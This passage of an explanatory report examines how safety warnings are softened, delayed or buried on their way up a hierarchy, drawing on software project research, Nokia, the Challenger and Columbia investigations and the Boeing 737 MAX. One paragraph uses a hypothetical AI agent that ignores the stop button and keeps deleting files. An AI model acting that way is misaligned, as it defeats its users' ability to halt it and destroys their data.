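Research on software projects comes closer to measuring how managers filter information, because project managers have to report progress regularly. MIT Sloan Management Review cites a study of 56 software project managers by Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), who found that status reports were biased 60 per cent of the time and that the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so at least 40 per cent of reports made the project look better than it was. Managers who report pessimistically may be trying to lower expectations or get more resources. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites the same study alongside older work on the "ninety percent" syndrome, in which managers exaggerate how much of a project is complete.

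These percentages show that slanting reports is ordinary behaviour and doesn't happen only in companies heading for disaster. They should not be used as *p* in the formula, because an optimistic report can still mention the failed stops, and an unbiased one can leave them out if nobody told the project manager.

It is less clear whether status reports become more biased when more is at stake. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on government computer systems, found more bias in projects that were large, important or had too few controls. Snow and colleagues found no significant difference between high-risk and low-risk projects. Both results can be right, since an important project isn't necessarily risky. Neither suggests that managers become more candid as the danger grows.

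Tighter controls can also backfire. Carrier Management describes a study of state government managers who answered to an oversight board, some of whom tried to thwart auditors who questioned them. The auditors concluded that the managers were incompetent or deceptive and looked harder, which made the managers more defensive and their reports less accurate. Ronald Thompson, one of the researchers, advises executives to "trust, but verify" by asking people at different levels who are close to the project. This informal second channel probably works best when executives use it routinely, before anyone is under suspicion.

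### Nokia's missing bad news

In 2007 Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34 per cent, and in early 2011 it turned to Microsoft for the software it had failed to build. To find out what had gone wrong, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts for *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016).

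At least one warning reached Nokia's chief executive. About a year before the iPhone came out, a middle manager pointed out in a market review that the company had no touch-screen products. The chief executive agreed, forwarded the email to his subordinates with the words "Please take action on this", and, according to a manager who worked close to him, brought the subject up at every executive meeting.

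The executives did not learn that their own software organisation couldn't deliver such a phone on time, because middle managers were afraid to tell them. Several described the chairman, a former chief executive, as someone who shouted at people, and another executive had once pounded a table so hard that pieces of fruit went flying. One manager sat in a meeting about an "insanely optimistic deadline" for a critical part of a product, felt his heart race at the thought of objecting, and kept quiet. A software unit that expected to be late said nothing because it thought another unit would slip first, which would let it ask for six more weeks. One supervisor told a subordinate to move the data points on a chart to the right before it went to executives.

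The difference between the two warnings may be that the one about software embarrassed the middle managers, who had to admit they had made a promise that was impossible to keep. The warning about touch screens concerned competitors, whom the executives already feared.

The optimism also ruled out some remedies. One executive recalled that phones came out one or two years late, but people always talked about them as one or two months from being ready. Six months therefore looked like a long delay, and nobody began improvements that would have taken that long. Because of this filtering, Nokia lost the time in which it could still have fixed the software.

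Some warnings at Nokia were lost on the way up, and executives overruled others. A software manager who told them that their schedule was impossible lost some of his responsibilities because "someone else always said yes". One executive admitted that software staff had tried to say things were not going well, and said, "Concerns were ignored during the conversation." The executives also knew little about software, so they could not judge from a demonstration how much work remained.

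Vuori and Huy think middle managers hold back bad news more out of fear than calculation. One manager said he knew admitting a problem late would hurt him more than admitting it early, but he kept putting it off like a visit to the dentist. If Vuori and Huy are right, changing bonuses and promotions would not have been enough, because some managers were already acting against their own interests.

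The interviews began in late 2012, when everyone knew the outcome and middle managers had good reason to blame their bosses, which weakens the study as evidence for this argument. Vuori and Huy tried to guard against this by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking their accounts against internal documents and notes from the time. They also sent their findings to 331 former Nokia managers and invited them to disagree. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 confirmed the main points.

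Evidence from one company also can't establish that fear led to failure. Vuori and Huy note that Apple under Steve Jobs seems to have had a somewhat similar climate of fear. Their explanation for Apple's different outcome is that Jobs worked closely enough on the technology that frightened managers could not mislead him about it. On that account, fear of a boss is dangerous when the boss can't check what people tell him.

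### How managers make a concern stronger

Research on amplifying mostly deals with ideas and business issues, but many of the methods also apply to warnings of danger. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford note in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993) that top managers have time for only a few of the many issues they could consider. Middle managers influence which issues get attention by deciding what to push and how to present it. Dutton and Ashford call this *issue selling*.

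*Moves That Matter* (2001) analysed 82 accounts by hospital managers of their successful and unsuccessful attempts to raise issues with senior management. The managers connected an issue to goals that the organisation already valued, brought in other people, prepared carefully and chose their moment. They were explaining their own successes and failures, so the accounts show what experienced managers believe works, but not whether it does.

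The team manager with the stop-button problem could do all of this in a few days. Running the test a thousand times on a second set of equipment should produce about 15 failures if the original rate was right and the agent is at fault, and none if the equipment was the only cause. The manager could also explain that if customers press stop 10,000 times in the first month, a failure rate of 1.5 per cent means the agent will keep deleting files on 150 of those occasions. The head of customer support, who would have to deal with the affected customers, might be willing to sign the memo, which would make it much harder for the director to turn it into a green row.

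Selling a concern can also distort it. A manager who needs a neat business case may leave out any uncertainty, or wait for a solution that would make the case more attractive while the launch gets closer. Managers may also be tempted to exaggerate. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, calling every danger "serious" is no more informative than calling every danger "fine", and an executive will soon learn to ignore both.

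Colleagues can also keep a concern alive after a leader has turned it down. In *The Voice Cultivation Process* (2021), Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed a health care team for more than two years and traced what happened to ideas from its less powerful members. Some ideas that the team did not take up at first were eventually used because teammates brought them back at later meetings. They repeated the idea, asked questions that made it clearer, vouched for it, showed that it could work, or pointed out flaws that the team then fixed.

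This study suggests that a boss's first refusal need not be final, and that people with little power of their own can help to reverse it. The usual picture of voice, in which one person speaks and one boss says yes or no, leaves this out. The process is slow, so it is better suited to concerns about a test procedure that has been inadequate for a year than to concerns about a launch two weeks away.

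Managers who amplify a concern may risk less than they fear. In *Amplifying Voice in Organizations* (2021), Bain, Kreps and colleagues ran experiments in which one person repeated another's contribution and gave that person credit. Observers thought more highly of both of them. Repeating a colleague's suggestion in a meeting is much safer than telling a vice president that a launch is dangerous, so the result may not hold for serious warnings. But giving credit is useful either way, because an executive who knows which engineer ran the test can ask that engineer about it.

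Senior leaders can affect how likely managers are to amplify concerns, even without handling a particular concern themselves. Detert and Treviño's interviews in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* showed that employees think about leaders several levels above them. They argue that these leaders affect voice both through their own contact with staff and through the managers in between. If the vice president regularly asks engineers what worries them, the team manager knows that a buried test result may come out anyway, and has more reason to report it first. Some managers will still see these conversations as a threat, especially if they suspect that the vice president is comparing them with their own staff. A vice president can reduce that risk by telling the team manager what came up and by not treating every surprise as the manager's failure.

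### When managers amplify

The evidence suggests managers are more likely to pass a concern on without softening it when they believe someone will act on it, can risk annoying their boss, and have the time and evidence to make a case. No study here tests these conditions together for safety warnings.

Managers don't need the power to solve a problem if they know who has that power. UNC Executive Development advises managers who can't act on an employee's concern to explain why and to say how they will pass it to someone who can. To do this, a team manager needs a named person to write to and a date by which that person must answer.

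It is harder to make managers secure enough to risk displeasing their boss. The few middle managers at Nokia who confronted executives tended to have achievements and money of their own. One had worked there for over 15 years, made important innovations and earned millions of euros. Vuori and Huy suggest that companies might keep such people partly because they are more willing to deliver bad news. This man's independence helped him speak up, but nobody listened. Colleagues said he was "completely sidelined", and Nokia's executives preferred newer people with a can-do attitude.

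Whether middle managers speak up depends heavily on their own bosses. They are subordinates too, so what encourages other employees to speak up should also encourage them. SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, links hostility from supervisors to employees speaking up less afterwards. Entrepreneur reports that respondents in the software research were more truthful when they thought their employers were honest with them. Nokia's executives, however, hid how worried they were about competitors, partly to protect sales and morale, so middle managers saw little reason to risk an argument over a threat that did not seem urgent.

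Nokia later tried to change how its leaders talked to each other. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, studied its move from phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) describes the research, which drew on 120 interviews, and reports that the board set new rules for conversations with top managers and that trust increased. The board also had the managers generate many options instead of defending one, and nudged them to look at data that contradicted their instincts. Nokia replaced its chief executive and sold its phone business during the same period, so nobody can say how much the new rules achieved by themselves. The rules applied to conversations far above the level of the people who had moved the data points on the chart.

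## What did the Challenger investigation find about how the warning was lost?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching because of the cold weather. Four senior NASA officials told the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, that they had not known of this objection before the launch.

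The commission questioned people at every level and collected memos going back to 1977, so the warning can be traced from one level to the next. NASA divided responsibility for the shuttle into four levels. Thiokol and the other contractors were Level IV. Level III included the managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was in charge of the boosters. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore, at NASA headquarters, was Level I. Before each flight, problems were supposed to be reported up from the contractors to Moore through a series of "flight readiness reviews".

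### Why cold weather mattered

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. The rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed the gap. When the fuel ignited, the pressure was meant to push the first ring into the gap, with the second ring as a backup. A layer of putty was meant to keep hot gas away from the rubber.

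Thiokol expected the pressure to close the joint more tightly, but a 1977 test showed that it bent the metal apart, so the rubber had to spring back fast enough to fill a widening gap. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint would open. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight the joint had less than a second to seal. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol thought the backup ring would seal in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition but had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

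### The warnings before 1986

Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported in October 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to the boosters' chief engineer in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received them.

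In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings, although the design allowed for no burning. Marshall again filtered out the bad news, omitting the damage from the next top-level readiness review and from its own problem-tracking system. But some bad news did reach the top. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring could not be relied on as a backup, and three months later headquarters waived the rule requiring one. The official who signed the waiver recalled that the booster had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

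After gas damaged more rings in early 1984, Marshall told Level I that the burning could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA's deputy administrator ordered a review, which took more than a year. Meanwhile, on a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, and that ring never sealed.

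The link with cold appeared in January 1985, when a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Soot got past the first ring in four joints, and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, demanded a full history of the problem. The 18-page analysis he took to the next review up concluded that cold made leaks more likely. By the time it reached Level I on 21 February, it was a single page with no mention of temperature.

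That summer Mulloy put a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a formal flag meaning the problem had to be dealt with before each flight, and then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required such constraints to be reported to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore heard of this one.

On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. He wrote that if the nozzle failure happened in one of the joints between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team, and Lund announced one three weeks later, so the warning had got past the first layer of management. That August, Thiokol and Marshall managers also briefed headquarters on every known case of ring damage, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying.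 The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to have required a repair before the next flight.

The new team got little help. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report in October with the word "HELP!" He had come to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." He had told his colleagues, but nobody who could stop the shipments.

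In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, drafted the request to close the O-ring problem, later explaining that he did so "because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, who would argue against the launch seven weeks later, sent the request to Marshall. Marshall's tracking system then listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called a clerical error. The O-rings did not come up in any of Challenger's readiness reviews.

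### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Early that afternoon a Marshall manager asked whether Thiokol had any concerns about the cold, and the question reached the engineers in Utah. This is what happened to their answer, in Florida time:

| Time | Hop | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 pm | Ebeling to McDonald | McDonald asks for calculations and wants Lund involved | Amplifying |
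| 5:45 pm | Thiokol to Marshall | Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager, urges his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich | Amplifying |
| Evening | Reinartz to Aldrich | Reinartz decides not to tell him | Silence |
| 7:00 pm | Reinartz and Mulloy to William Lucas, Marshall's director | They mention a concern, but not that Lovingood wants Lucas at the next meeting | Filtering |
| 8:45 pm | Thiokol to Marshall | Lund recommends no launch below 53°F | Passed on in full |
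| 10:30 pm | Thiokol's engineers to its managers | Four managers reverse the recommendation | Overruling |
| 11:00 pm | Thiokol to Marshall | Thiokol recommends launching and leaves out that its engineers still object; no engineer speaks up | Filtering and silence |
| 11:30 pm | Mulloy and Reinartz to Aldrich | They discuss ice and recovery ships | Filtering |
| 5:00 am | Mulloy and Reinartz to Lucas | They describe the concern as resolved | Filtering |
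| Morning | Lucas to Aldrich and Moore | He does not mention it | Silence |

Thiokol reversed its recommendation after Marshall had challenged it. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and Mulloy pointed out that a 53°F limit might rule out launching until April. But Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol could still have stopped the launch by repeating that advice.

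Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the danger again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice presidents then decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

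Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that, because O-rings had burned before and the joints had held. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had influenced him much.

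Marshall did not hear the argument inside Thiokol because the line was muted. When Reinartz asked afterwards whether anyone disagreed, the engineers said nothing. Boisjoly testified that he had done all he could and that managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers. To the people at Marshall, Thiokol therefore seemed to have looked at its data again and changed its mind. Lucas said he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

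Mulloy said he did not tell Aldrich about the O-rings because the concern was a Level III issue, it had been resolved, and no launch rule had been broken. Yet he did telephone Aldrich that night about a less serious problem, the risk of losing the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. NASA's written limit for weather in the recovery area obliged him to discuss that risk, but NASA had no written limit for the temperature of the joints.

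A safety office might have provided a second route for the warning. But according to the commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and there was none on the team that managed the countdown.

Another warning lost much of its force the next morning after being relayed just once. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, feared that ice on the launch pad would damage it. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. One of them told the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly", and Aldrich took this as a reservation rather than a refusal. Ice did not cause the accident, and even the commission found it hard to interpret Rockwell's words as a recommendation against launching.

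### Could better charts have stopped the launch?

Thiokol's engineers believed cold was dangerous, but their evidence looked weak that evening. When Marshall asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that far more soot had got through on the coldest flight. He was right, but he was relying on his own inspection of the parts.

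The managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged, and those were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the commission added the flights with no damage, it found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

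That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the results. Its count also leaves out the nozzle joints, which were often damaged in warm weather. Marshall had also raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, which blew holes in the putty and let gas through, and all four cold flights came after that change. But even among the 15 flights after the change, the commission's table shows damage on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warm ones. The pattern was probably real, and someone could have found it in a few hours with the flight records.

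Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, made this criticism famous in *Visual Explanations* (1997). He argued that the engineers had the right answer but failed to show it, and that one graph of damage against temperature would have made the danger plain. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte had misunderstood both the argument and the data. They said his graph mixed ring and air temperatures, and combined different kinds of damage although the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past the rings. They also said the engineers did not have all the temperatures he plotted.

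A complete comparison would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight. But the engineers had only an afternoon to prepare, and Boisjoly testified that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber behaved. Better charts also would not have changed who had the burden of proof. If engineers need a statistical case to stop a launch, a readiness review has lost most of the protection it is supposed to give.

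### Withheld information or accepted risk?

The commission blamed a flawed decision process and Marshall's tendency to handle serious problems internally instead of reporting them. *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, summarises the verdict as a failure by managers at Marshall and Thiokol to prevent "a predictable accident". On this account, people who knew about the danger kept it from those who could have stopped the launch.

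The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that engineers and managers had largely followed the rules and had gradually come to see burned O-rings as acceptable, though she had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. After each flight they measured the damage, found it within what tests had shown the ring could survive, and recorded it as an acceptable risk, which became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept results outside the original design limits as normal because no disaster has followed.

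Vaughan argued that senior officials knew so little because of *structural secrecy*, the way an organisation's structure can hide information even if nobody intends it to. Specialists understand only their own part, documents are too long to read, and each level sees a summary from the level below. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, adds that she saw pressure to produce, loyalty to the hierarchy and rule-following as parts of the same culture.

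The commission also noticed the drift. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared it to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer. The two accounts differ mainly on whether managers knew they were holding back something serious.

Some of the commission's evidence supports Vaughan. The commission found that Marshall's project managers believed the rings had ample margin. Mulloy asked for the full history of the damage in 1985 and took part in the reporting to headquarters, which someone trying to hide the damage would be unlikely to do. McDonald's letter asking to close the problem also suggests that even people who later opposed the launch had accepted the burning as something to fix while the shuttle kept flying.

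Other evidence is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Marshall did not report the launch constraint to Level II, although a rule required it. Aldrich testified that the programme's requirements obliged managers to bring critical problems to him and Moore. Mulloy could reply that the problem was no longer critical once Thiokol had withdrawn its objection, but that reasoning let the managers who wanted to launch decide whether their superiors would hear about the dispute. Lovingood worked in the same office and the same culture as Reinartz, yet he thought that Aldrich should know.

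Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected in a 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's emphasis on culture left too little room for power. At the private meeting at Thiokol, for example, Boisjoly and Thompson still did not see the danger as normal, but they were overruled by managers who outranked them and whose biggest concern may have been an unhappy customer.

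Vaughan's theory seems to explain the years from 1981 to 1985 better than deliberate concealment does. It explains the night before the launch less well, because a clear warning reached Marshall and people with more authority rejected it, then told their superiors little or nothing. Training managers to notice slowly changing standards might have helped in 1984, but by the evening of 27 January, a rule requiring any recommendation against launching to go to Moore, even if the contractor later withdrew it, would probably have done more.

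### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle. According to NASA (2013), a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long broke off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Hot air entered the damaged wing when Columbia returned on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

Foam had hit shuttles since the first flights, although the design did not allow for it. Managers had come to treat the damage as a repair job between missions. A few months before Columbia's flight, another shuttle lost a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank, and for the first time managers did not classify such a loss as an anomaly.

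Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day but could not see what it had done to the wing. Bob Page, who led the group studying the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to try to get images of Columbia in orbit, which would have meant asking the military. According to the investigation board's account, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, Hale also phoned Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, to tell her about the strike. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer coordinating the damage assessment, emailed a manager to ask whether the crew could inspect the wing, but never got an answer.

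The board counted three requests for images. When Ham learned on 22 January that somebody wanted them, she asked other managers, but not the engineers assessing the damage, whether there was a formal requirement. None of the managers knew of one, and NASA withdrew its enquiry to the Defense Department. The engineers now had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the images they needed to assess its severity. Rocha wrote an angry email in protest but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his managers.

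Ham later told reporters that no formal request had reached her and that her team had not discussed the matter in its meetings (Spaceflight Now, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, 2003). Her account can be true and the warning still lost, because the requests travelled through informal contacts and nobody with authority treated them as official. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had also prevented it from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. Gehman added that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome, according to Tim Furniss of Flightglobal.

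The engineers' assessment was also filtered. They used a computer model called Crater, which had been tested with pieces about 400 times smaller than the foam. It predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. The board found that Ham's team never received a full account of these assumptions and doubts.

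The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. The board found that NASA had long accepted damage, as it had before Challenger, and had again required engineers to prove a danger instead of requiring managers to prove safety. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), a chapter of the report, adds that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*, board member Steven Wallace said, "It didn't get fixed last time." NASA later introduced formal procedures for dissent, and its 2024 Starliner test flight strained them.

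Another chapter of the board's report, *History as Cause*, compares the two accidents at length. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out that Vaughan largely wrote this chapter, so it is not independent support for her theory. In a later comparison, Vaughan argues that technical experts "defined risk away" before both accidents by repeatedly treating anomalies as normal. The history of the foam fits this argument well.

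Ham's emails fit this explanation less well, because she had not fully accepted the foam as normal. On 21 January she wrote to her boss that the argument for continuing to fly after the earlier foam loss "was lousy then and still is". But she seems to have been thinking mainly about the next mission, which NASA might have to delay if the argument failed. Earlier that morning she had told her team that the strike was not really a factor for Columbia's flight, "because there is not much we can do about it".

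## What did the 737 MAX investigations find about internal warnings?

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing engineers had asked about almost exactly this danger between 2012 and 2016.

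*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, covers what happened to their questions as one of its main subjects. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Many of the records are emails from the time, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But the staff chose among them in hindsight, and even called one engineer's concern "remarkably prophetic".

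### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. It read the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots cut power to the stabiliser. The version Boeing had already built for an Air Force tanker had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

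At first, MCAS on the MAX worked only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but it did not redo its analysis of what would happen if something failed.

One warning got lost at the airline. The day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, worked out what was happening, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain logged the alerts they had seen but not that they had cut the power, so the next crew did not know about the fix.

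### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

In November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about simulator runs in which the stabiliser moved without a command. One pilot had reacted in about four seconds, but the other had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, uses that word for failures likely to kill several people and normally destroy the plane. The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and design the system to a stricter standard.

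Boeing kept the less strict rating, "hazardous". Between 2015 and 2018 it repeated the test result in six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements, describing four seconds as a typical reaction and more than ten as a slow one. If the 2012 email covered all the runs, the "typical" and "slow" reactions came from one pilot each.

The rating also assumed that pilots would be trained to recognise the problem. But a central goal of the MAX programme was that pilots of the previous 737 should not need simulator training. If the FAA had required it, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane, or up to nearly $400 million if Southwest bought every plane it had an option on. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, even though another group at Boeing was relying on pilots'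 knowledge of it. The request came about three hours after senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

Boeing recorded the result six times, but Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, both told the committee that they had not known about it. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, its customers or their pilots about it. Boeing replied that the rules had not required it to share the documents with the FAA.

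### Questions about the single sensor

In December 2015 an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether the aircraft was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether the software carried out some check, but Boeing continued to rely on a single sensor.

The question came up again the following June, after a test flight on which MCAS kept undoing the pilot's adjustments to the stabiliser. An engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, unless a pilot fought MCAS and eventually found the stabiliser far out of position. The crews of both flights that crashed later faced that situation.

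At a meeting on 22 June 2016, participants decided that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS. They thought that other systems would react to a bad sensor reading and that the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. Boeing replied to the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation and concluded that crews could manage with well-understood techniques.

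Boeing's answer is a fair description of what happened, since people with relevant expertise did discuss the concern and give reasons for rejecting it, but those reasons were weak. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false activation like a *runaway stabiliser*, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds. But a bad sensor reading also sets off several other alarms, and the US air accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would react to all of them at once. Boeing also recorded its reasoning in an email rather than in the formal certification records, where an outsider might have noticed the gap.

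Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice. Each engineer formally reported to the head of a technical speciality rather than to Teal, who said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". An engineer's concern could therefore be passed up from boss to boss without reaching the person who approved the design.

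### Two warnings that managers heard

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, wanted the MAX to have *synthetic airspeed*, a backup that calculates the plane's speed from other data and can also help reveal a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing's 787 already had it. In 2013 a technical pilot warned in an email that making it standard would probably jeopardise the goal of avoiding simulator training. A year later an internal Boeing document recommended synthetic airspeed for the 737 as one of eight changes to prevent pilots from losing control.

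After the crashes, Ewbank filed an ethics complaint inside Boeing describing how managers had handled the proposal. According to press accounts cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, managers heard the proposal three times and rejected it because of its cost and possible effect on training, with Teal making the final decision. Ewbank later wrote to a Senate committee that in 2015 a manager had told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Leverkuhn said he first heard of the proposal from the press. He added that the programme sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, or because the plane did not require them.

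It is uncertain whether the backup would have saved anyone. The committee thought it might have given the Indonesian crew another clue, but the Ethiopian crew diagnosed the sensor failure correctly and still crashed. Ewbank's complaint came too late to serve as a warning, but it shows that he still feared retaliation after two crashes, despite what he called "all official assurances".

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, warned about conditions there as the company was raising production from 47 planes a month to 52. Suppliers could not keep up, and by June 2018 more than three dozen unfinished planes stood outside. That month Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, about exhausted workers and pressure to meet the schedule. He wrote that "right now all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to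 put his family on a Boeing plane.

Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would halt production over problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept raising production and rehired retired workers to help. Pierson took early retirement.

Pierson had reached a powerful manager, but that manager was responsible for output, and someone else needed to decide whether to pause production. The crashes do not prove that Pierson was right about the factory, because MCAS was a design problem and the faulty sensor on the Indonesian plane was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before.

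### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Like regulators in other countries, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it has limited staff and these employees know the product well. During the MAX's development, Boeing called them authorised representatives. They checked designs and tests on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

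Representatives could have provided a second route for concerns, directly from the company to the regulator. But in a November 2016 Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The results suggest that many representatives did not feel independent of their employer, though they do not show how often pressure changed a decision.

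At least four representatives knew about the ten-second result, and the engineer who asked about the single sensor was also a representative. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, another representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

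In another case, Boeing discovered in August 2017 that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX planes. A representative agreed that the repair could wait until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, while the software's supplier believed that Boeing had told the airlines. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the fault. The FAA's acting head later said that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that it had to work because it was part of the approved design.

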